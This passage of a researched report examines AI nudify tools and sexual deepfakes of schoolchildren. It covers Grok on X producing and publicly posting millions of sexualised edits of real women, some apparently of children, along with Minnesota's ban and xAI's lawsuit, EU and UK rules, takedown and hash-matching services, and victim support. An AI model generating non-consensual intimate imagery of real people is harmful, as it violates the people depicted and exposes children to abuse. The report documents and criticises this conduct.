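All of these measures are designed for nudify tools that are separate products. Grok is a general assistant that xAI also runs inside the social network X. Reports that it would edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie began in May 2025. In late December, many X users started asking for such pictures of women they did not know, and Grok posted the results publicly in reply.

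The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) repeats the estimate. The count includes images of people in swimwear, so most of the pictures were probably not nudes.

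A separate analysis of one day in early January counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake websites combined. The comparison covers only publicly displayed images, so it generally misses the output of nudify services, which normally send images only to the customer.

On 9 January 2026 X stopped Grok from posting images in reply to non-paying users. Five days later xAI announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing, but reporters found that paying users, and people on Grok's separate app and website, still could. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok that month and restored access within about three weeks. Campaigners asked Apple and Google to remove the Grok app from their stores, saying it broke the stores' rules. Users were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

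Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In its suit against Minnesota, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and that 244 people had been arrested. The reports may include pictures uploaded by users as well as those made by Grok.

Removing every dedicated nudify app would not have stopped people from misusing general tools such as Grok. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that users had also got ChatGPT and Gemini to show photographed women in bikinis. But a company like xAI is easier to control than an operator in Minsk. It has offices, investors and other products to protect, and it can change its software for everyone at once. xAI told the court that it could switch off the relevant editing feature selectively. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong,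 2026) reports that Grok changed in Minnesota within weeks of the state's ban taking effect in August.

### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* explains that Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators. Minnesota legislators heard from three women who were among dozens targeted by the same trusted friend. One of them, Molly Kelly, said a 12-year-old could make a fake of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". The final vote on the ban was 197 to 1.

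The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it. Nudifying a picture of an identifiable person means showing an intimate part that the original did not, so realistically that a reasonable person would think it was that person's. The law also bans advertising such a service. It exempts software that requires substantial skill from the user, so ordinary photo editors remain legal.

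The state can seek up to $500,000 for each access, download or use. If a student used one app to make fakes of ten classmates, the operator could owe up to $5 million. The classmates could also sue the operator for up to three times their losses, including mental anguish. The law does not punish the student or the school.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 31 July and again on 4 September. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear serious harm. He also found that the public interest favoured the state. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

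On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put Minnesota's law on hold while xAI's case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court had not announced a further ruling by early December. It has upheld convictions over morphed sexual images of real children, so its order is not evidence that it considers them protected speech, and the dispute is over the rest of what the law covers.

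### Is the ban too broad?

xAI's main argument is that the law restricts far more speech than it needs to. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, set out the strongest points in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The law applies even if the person in the picture agreed to it. A company is liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it. "Intimate part" includes the inner thigh, and the law has no exception for satire of public officials. Faced with $500,000 an image, a company may withdraw a lawful product from the state altogether.

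In August, the U.S. Justice Department sided with xAI in the case over Minnesota's ban on nudify tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department noted that the ban goes further than federal law, but took no position on whether the judge should block it immediately.

Minnesota's lawyers replied that the law regulates a product's features, not speech. If they are right, the state only has to show that the law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. If the law targets speech because of its content, the state has to show that no less restrictive rule would work as well, and few laws survive that test. Courts also consider a law's purpose, which helps the state. But the law applies only if a picture shows certain parts of the body, so it is hard to argue that it doesn't depend on content.

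The state argued in response that the law leaves satire alone because nobody would mistake a parody for a real picture. That holds for an absurd image, but a caption can make clear that a realistic one is also a joke, and the law's test depends only on the picture. On consent, the state said that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. On companies that try to prevent misuse, it cited xAI's own figures as proof that the company knew what its users were doing.

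xAI also argued that existing laws against sharing such images are enough. The state replied that those laws help only after someone has found the image and identified who shared it, and that the harm begins when the tool makes it. School cases support the state here. If a boy shows a fake to his friends on a bus, there is no post for a platform to take down.

Kosseff said there is no debate about whether states can regulate intimate images of children, so a ban limited to pictures of minors would be much easier to defend than a broader one. But software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so a careful company would have to block both.

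### The European Union

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through a regulation dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The ban addresses two of the objections to Minnesota's law because it allows for consent and for companies that take precautions.

| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool must not make | A realistic image showing an intimate part that the original did not show | Realistic images, video or audio of a person's intimate parts or sexual activity; any CSAM |
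| If the person shown consents | Still banned | Allowed if the consent is explicit, but never for CSAM |
| If the company has safeguards | No exception | Allowed if they are adequate |
| Maximum penalty | $500,000 for each access, download or use | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in early December 2026 | On hold during xAI's appeal | In force since 2 December |

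*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) is the source for the penalties and the wording on consent, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* is the source for the exception for safeguards. Regulators and companies will probably argue most about which safeguards are adequate. xAI says Grok has "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, while Minnesota's lawyers describe a flood of illegal images from the same product.

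The ban covers use as well as sale, but the AI Act generally exempts individuals who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A student who makes a fake of a classmate is therefore unlikely to be fined under the Act, and his case would stay with the juvenile court or the data protection authority, as in Spain. An operator outside Europe with no property there may ignore a fine. Regulators would then have to put pressure on the hosts, app stores and payment companies that do business in the EU.

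### Britain and Australia

In December 2025 the British government promised to make it a crime to create or supply a nudify tool. It repeated the promise in January, during the Grok scandal, and said it would create the offence through a crime bill already before Parliament. The same bill proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse material.

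Britain's online regulator, Ofcom, already had a less direct power. In November 2025 it fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for failing to check that visitors were adults. The company had by then blocked British visitors. Age checks would keep out some students, but the fine did not address whether the people in the pictures had consented.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has acted against suppliers one at a time. In September 2025 she formally warned a British-based company whose nudify services had featured in cases at Australian schools, threatening a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In November the company withdrew three services from Australia, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. The Australian government also announced in September that it would legislate to restrict access to nudify tools by requiring technology companies to block them.

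### Do the tools come back?

The history of one community shows both how removal fails and how it can work. In February 2018 Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, which had over 90,000 subscribers. Ding and colleagues write that many of them moved to a new site, which came to call itself the largest deepfake community. That site closed for good in May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had cut it off and that it had lost data.

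Requests that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan in early 2026 show that demand continued after that site was gone, too. Copies of the nudify app that could not produce images of men also kept circulating after its developers withdrew it in 2019, within days of the first press coverage.

Traffic counts do not show whether removals have reduced the trade in nudify tools. The research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 sites in September 2023. Indicator counted an average of 18.5 million visitors a month to 85 sites in the first half of 2025. The lower figure does not establish a fall, because the two lists contain different sites and neither count includes phone apps, Telegram or Grok. A better test would track traffic to the same tools, their successors and general chatbots before and after a ban. The EU's ban would allow this if somebody recorded the traffic before 2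 December.

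## What help do victims get, and does it work?

A student shown in a sexual deepfake may need help getting the image removed, staying apart from whoever made it, and coping. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule for removing images, in force since May 2026, works best for pictures on public sites, but in the documented school cases the pictures mostly spread through private chats and phones. Researchers have tested few forms of support for these students, so schools mostly rely on expert advice.

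### What research on young people found

Most research on minors concerns real images. *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* (Hellevik, Haugen and Överlien, 2025) reviewed studies of victims aged 10 to 24. The harms included psychological distress and social isolation, and some victims changed schools or lost jobs. The review defines the abuse as taking, sharing or threatening to share nude or sexual images without consent, which does not explicitly include making a fake. Its age range also covers university students and young workers as well as schoolchildren.

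*Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents* (2023) links the sharing of teenagers' images to their depression and self-esteem. The link could run in both directions, because unhappy teenagers may be easier targets. According to the study, most earlier research on victims used adult samples.

The American Academy of Pediatrics warns in *The Impact of Deepfakes, Synthetic Pornography, Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material* that a child shown in a deepfake may face bullying, do worse at school and lose confidence about the future. This is clinical opinion, but it matches what the Lancaster victims told the judge about anxiety attacks and trouble concentrating. Their case was serious enough to reach a court, so it cannot show how a typical victim is affected.

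No study appears to have tracked the attendance or marks of students shown in sexual deepfakes. Schools already record both, so a district with several cases could compare them in the months before and after each case was reported.

### What research on adults found

The most detailed research on deepfake victims comes from Australia. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 adults who had been shown in fake sexual images, or threatened with this, and ten who had made or shared such images. The victims were 18 to 49 years old, and 11 of the 15 were women. They described anxiety, depression and shame, and one said she had drunk heavily.

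Several of the fifteen volunteers interviewed withdrew from other people. One woman left social media and her WhatsApp groups, and felt anxious about being in a room with others. Another now sends photographs only to close friends and family. A student who leaves group chats can lose touch with most of her class. Interviews with so few volunteers cannot show how common these reactions are, and the people worst affected may not have wanted to be interviewed.

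Larger surveys provide figures but mix fakes with other kinds of abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which 957 adult victims reported how their most significant experience had made them feel. About 61 per cent reported negative feelings such as humiliation or fear. The other 39 per cent felt neutral or positive, for example flattered or amused. Women were more likely than men to report harm. Schools should therefore ask a student how she is affected rather than assume that she is devastated, or fine because she seems calm.

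### Does a fake do less harm than a real image?

Some people argue that a fake does less harm because nobody has seen the girl's body and she can truthfully deny that the picture is of her. In Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*, nearly a quarter of teenagers who had encountered AI sexual content also said that fake nudes are less harmful than real pornography, because "no one gets hurt". But teenagers surveyed by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, rated abuse with nude deepfakes as worse than abuse with real images.

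Flynn and colleagues' interviews help explain the second view. The victims described much the same harms as people in studies of real images, plus the strain of having to prove that the picture was fake. One woman found that her manager had followed a fake OnlyFans account containing her images, believing it was her side business. Another dreaded having to convince a male police officer that her images were fake. Telling people that an image is fake also doesn't always work. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept relying on a deepfake after researchers told them it was fabricated.

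Nobody seems to have compared the distress of students shown in fakes with that of similar students shown in real images, so it is unknown which group suffers more on average. No good evidence justifies a weaker response to fakes.

### Asking a platform to remove an image

Suppose a boy posts a fake nude of a 15-year-old classmate on Instagram on a Friday evening, and a friend tells her. Under the Take It Down Act, the girl or a parent can send Instagram a removal request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act, lists what a valid request must include:

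- the signature, which can be electronic, of the person shown or someone authorised to act for her, such as a parent
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that she believes in good faith that nobody had her consent to publish it
- contact details

The simplest way to identify the image is with a link, which the friend can copy without saving the picture. A saved copy may be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The girl does not have to prove that the image is fake, because the rule covers both real and fake images. The FTC, which enforces the rule, says she doesn't need an account with the platform. It also advises platforms to number every request so families can track it.

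The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If it fails, the family can complain to the FTC, which can seek a civil penalty. The FTC cannot remove the image, and the Act does not give the family a right to sue the platform.

The rule covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The FTC says covered services include social media, messaging, video-sharing and gaming. The rule excludes internet access providers and email, according to Mondaq, so it would not cover a picture one student emailed to another.

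Two days may also be too long to leave an image up. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a year of European data on how long five large platforms took to remove illegal content, then simulated how such content spreads. In the simulation, removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw the content, but removal after the longer delays found in the data did not. The simulation covered public networks. In a school of 1,000 students, an image could reach most people who would recognise the girl even sooner, because they are only a few messages apart.

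### Matching fingerprints

Free services can also block copies the victim has not found. They use hash matching, which recognises copies of an image by its digital fingerprint. Nobody can rebuild the image from its fingerprint.

| Service | Who can use it | What the user does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down, run by NCMEC | Anyone in the world shown in an image from when they were under 18 | Selects the file on their own device, which makes the fingerprint; the picture stays there | Participating platforms can scan their public or unencrypted services for it |
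| StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL | Adults, anywhere | The same | Participating platforms check matching images against their rules and can block them |
| Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the helpline Childline | Under-18s in the UK | Sends a link, or up to 50 images or videos, through a Childline account | Analysts assess the material, seek removal and share fingerprints of illegal images; counsellors offer support |

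NCMEC's service shares the Act's name but is older and separate from it. NCMEC's *Take It Down* page describes a fingerprint that identifies an exact copy. With the strictest kind, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint.

StopNCII fingerprints photographs with an open-source method called PDQ, which tolerates small changes to the image. PDQ shrinks the picture, records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros, and counts how many of these digits differ between two pictures. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places, while a recompressed copy usually differs from the original in only a few. Platforms typically accept up to about 31 differences as a match. PDQ will not recognise a new fake made from a different photograph, so the victim would have to fingerprint that image too.

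The larger obstacle is that the student seldom has the file. NCMEC tells users not to download or share an image to submit it, and to use the device that originally held it. This works for a teenager who sent someone a nude picture and still has it on a phone. A girl in a deepfake often knows of the image only because a friend described it, and the original is on the maker's phone. In that situation, NCMEC advises reporting the image to its CyberTipline or calling its helpline.

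Report Remove avoids part of this problem because a child can send a link, and it is the only one of the three that includes counselling. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* counts 1,894 reports in 2025, of which 1,175 led to action. About 21 per cent of the reports, or 397, included images the child believed someone had faked. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, more than double the 2025 rate.

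Many of the fakes probably did not come from classmates. Boys used the service most in 2025, and in about a third of the reports that led to action, the child was a victim of sexual extortion. Criminals also use fakes for sexual extortion. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial sextortion reports in which 11 per cent of those with identifiable tactics involved a fabricated image of the child.

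StopNCII is much larger, with 2 million images and more than 785,000 cases by the end of 2025, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. These totals reflect demand for the service but do not measure how often a platform found a match or how many victims later saw the image again.

### Private chats and phones

Removal works much less well in the school cases. The two boys in Lancaster traded images in a private Discord chat. The 48-hour rule covers Discord, and Discord still had the files when police asked. But the girls could not have told Discord where to look because they did not know which accounts the boys were using, and nobody else in the chat could have helped.

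A Snapchat message may disappear before a parent finds the form to request its removal, but a copy saved on someone's phone remains. In Almendralejo, Spain, boys shared deepfakes on WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents the company from scanning messages. NCMEC says the digital fingerprints it uses to identify images do not work on encrypted services, though group members can still report a message in the app. If a boy shows the image on his phone without sending it, no platform is involved.

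Adults also seem to share these images mostly through private channels. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), an earlier paper from the Australian interviews, found that those who shared them mostly used direct messages or private group chats.

Police or parents have to find the copies on phones, or the students who hold them have to give them up. A school can ask the parents of everyone in a chat to check their children's phones, but it should first ask the police whether they need the files as evidence. Police who seize the maker's phone also have the file, which the victim lacks, so they can get it fingerprinted more easily than she can.

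### Do platforms answer requests?

The clearest audit, described in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), predates the rule. Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-made nudes of fictional people to X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

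The difference is too large to be chance, though the study covered only one platform and images of adults. Li concluded that legal pressure works but relying on platforms' goodwill does not, which is a good argument for the 48-hour rule.

Copyright claims are a poor remedy for most students. A student normally owns the copyright in her selfies, and a fake made from one may infringe it, but someone else owns the copyright in a yearbook photo. Platforms also often give the complainant's name to the person who posted the image.

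*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reports that when the rule took effect, Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms and app services and found some way to make a request on all but Apple's. Bluesky's required an account, and no option in the Snapchat app mentioned deepfakes. This check doesn't show whether a platform would act on a request. Nobody appears to have repeated the Michigan test since the rule began.

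Official figures would help, but as of early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have published the number of complaints it had received. On the day the rule took effect, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to include their removals in the transparency reports that many already publish.

Even when a platform follows the rule perfectly, the victim has to do most of the work. Li points out that she must search for the images, document them, file the requests and start again when a picture reappears on another site. A parent or police officer can do much of this for her, and she may be glad not to look at the pictures again.

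Paying for help can make things worse. Advertisements for paid services can push the free official forms down the search results, according to research that Indicator cites. In October 2026 the FTC sued a company, alleging that it had falsely promised sextortion victims it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

### Wrongful removal

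Critics worry that the Act makes it too easy to get lawful material removed. Platforms can face a large penalty for leaving an image up but are immune if they remove one in good faith, even if the request was wrong. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She fears false requests will target trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. The Act does not require platforms to give the person who posted the material a chance to object.

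It is also unclear how closely a platform must examine a request, which the law firm ZwillGen calls perhaps the most significant unanswered question about the rule. The platform has only two days, which limits how carefully it can check.

The objection is weaker when a request really does concern a nude image of a schoolchild, since nobody has a lawful reason to post one. But a student could misuse the form to remove a classmate's ordinary beach photo, or a girl's post about what a boy did to her. Platforms could reduce this risk without exposing the victim again by allowing appeals while keeping the image down.

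### Counselling

Specialists largely agree that young victims need emotional support. *Practitioners' and researchers' perspectives on treatment needs and service provision* (2025) reports what people who work on online child sexual abuse think victims need from treatment. The most common answer, given by 25 participants, was emotional support for feelings such as shame and self-blame. Nineteen named trauma-focused help such as trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, ten named support in coping with images that may resurface, and nine named protective work such as getting images removed.

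One treatment is trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches children to manage distress, guides them in small steps through the memory of what happened and involves a parent. In randomised trials with sexually abused children, it reduced post-traumatic symptoms more than general supportive counselling did. The trials mainly involved children abused in person, and no trial appears to have tested the therapy on students shown in deepfakes.

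The therapy would probably need adapting. It often aims to show a child that a danger has passed, but a girl shown in a deepfake cannot be sure of that. Flynn and colleagues suggest borrowing from research on people in continuing danger, which treats watchfulness as a reasonable response to a real threat. A counsellor could acknowledge that the picture may come back and plan with the girl what she will do if it does.

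Few schools seem ready to offer even ordinary counselling, judging by what students told the Center for Democracy and Technology in 2024.

### Keeping the students apart

Separation has the best evidence of any measure a school can take by itself. Stay-away orders were among the building-wide measures that reduced sexual violence in the New York trial, but the trial did not isolate their effect. It also did not measure distress, so it cannot show whether separation helps victims recover.

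Schools also have to decide which student moves. Moving the girl is often easier for the school, because she will usually agree while the boy's parents may object. But she then loses her friends and teachers as well as her privacy, and classmates may take her move as a sign that she did something wrong. The victims in Hellevik and colleagues' review who changed schools may have chosen to leave, but some probably had no better option. Moving the boy avoids these harms, though Title IX bars the school from burdening him unreasonably before it decides the case.

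Advice for schools commonly recommends a single named contact, like the safeguarding lead in England. The victim only has to tell her story once, and one person is responsible for her timetable, her absences and any new rumours. No trial seems to have tested this, but it costs almost nothing. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (2026) found that unprepared teachers often didn't recognise fake images as sexual abuse, which led to inconsistent support for students.

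A school can also spare the girl from having to prove that the picture is fake. Staff can tell students and parents, without naming anyone or describing an image, that sharing sexual images of classmates is forbidden whether the images are real or fake. If staff stress only that the picture is fake, they imply that a girl in a real one would deserve less protection.

### Restorative meetings

Restorative justice usually centres on a meeting between the victim and the student who made the deepfake, led by a trained facilitator. In randomised trials involving crimes such as assault, robbery and burglary, victims who took part were generally more satisfied than those whose cases went only through the courts. The victims in those trials had agreed to meet the offender, and few if any of the cases were sexual, so the results may not apply to a teenager whose classmate made a sexual deepfake of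 her.

A meeting between a victim and the boy who made the deepfakes can go badly. She may agree to it only because the school wants the matter closed or because they share friends, and he may say it was only a joke. The Lancaster victim who accused one of the boys of "fake empathy" would have little reason to trust an apology given in exchange for a lighter punishment. In a case with 59 victims, some may want a meeting that others would find unbearable.

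While prosecution is still possible, a lawyer will probably tell the boy to admit nothing, and a meeting in which he refuses to answer could be worse for the victim than no meeting. Under the 2020 Title IX rule, an informal resolution requires a formal complaint and the voluntary written consent of both sides, and either side can withdraw before it is complete.

Facilitators can reduce the risks by meeting each student separately beforehand and letting the girl stop at any point. She could also describe the harm without facing him, by sending a letter or choosing someone to speak for her. These safeguards are based on professional experience, and no study appears to have tested them in school deepfake cases.

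### What victims say

Victims often want to be sure that the image is gone, but nobody can promise that. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that she would have liked to know it was "completely gone", but there was no guarantee once a few people had received it. Another said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." Schools and police could remove some of this uncertainty by reliably telling victims who had the picture, which phones police had searched and what they had found, but they often withhold this information.

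Disbelief and blame make the harm worse. The girl at Sixth Ward had told the truth all day, but her principal later defended the school's response by saying that children lie. Some victims blame themselves. One of the Australian women said she did not feel like a victim because she had come to feel partly responsible for the man's behaviour.

Fear of such reactions keeps many people from asking for help. In one survey summarised by *Prevalence and Impacts*, about 44 per cent of victims had told nobody, most often because they were embarrassed and next most often because they thought talking would not help. Those who did tell someone usually told a close friend. In a separate study of adult victims, only a third were confident they knew where to find support.

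Boys may find it hardest to ask for help, and the American Academy of Pediatrics says they are less likely than girls to tell anyone. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries and found that men were more likely than women to say someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Yet in a three-country study that Flynn and colleagues cite, people judged male victims of sexual deepfakes to be less harmed than female victims.

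Many teenagers would talk about AI sexual content if an adult made it easier. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 20 per cent had discussed it with a trusted adult, and more than a third said they had wanted to but had not.
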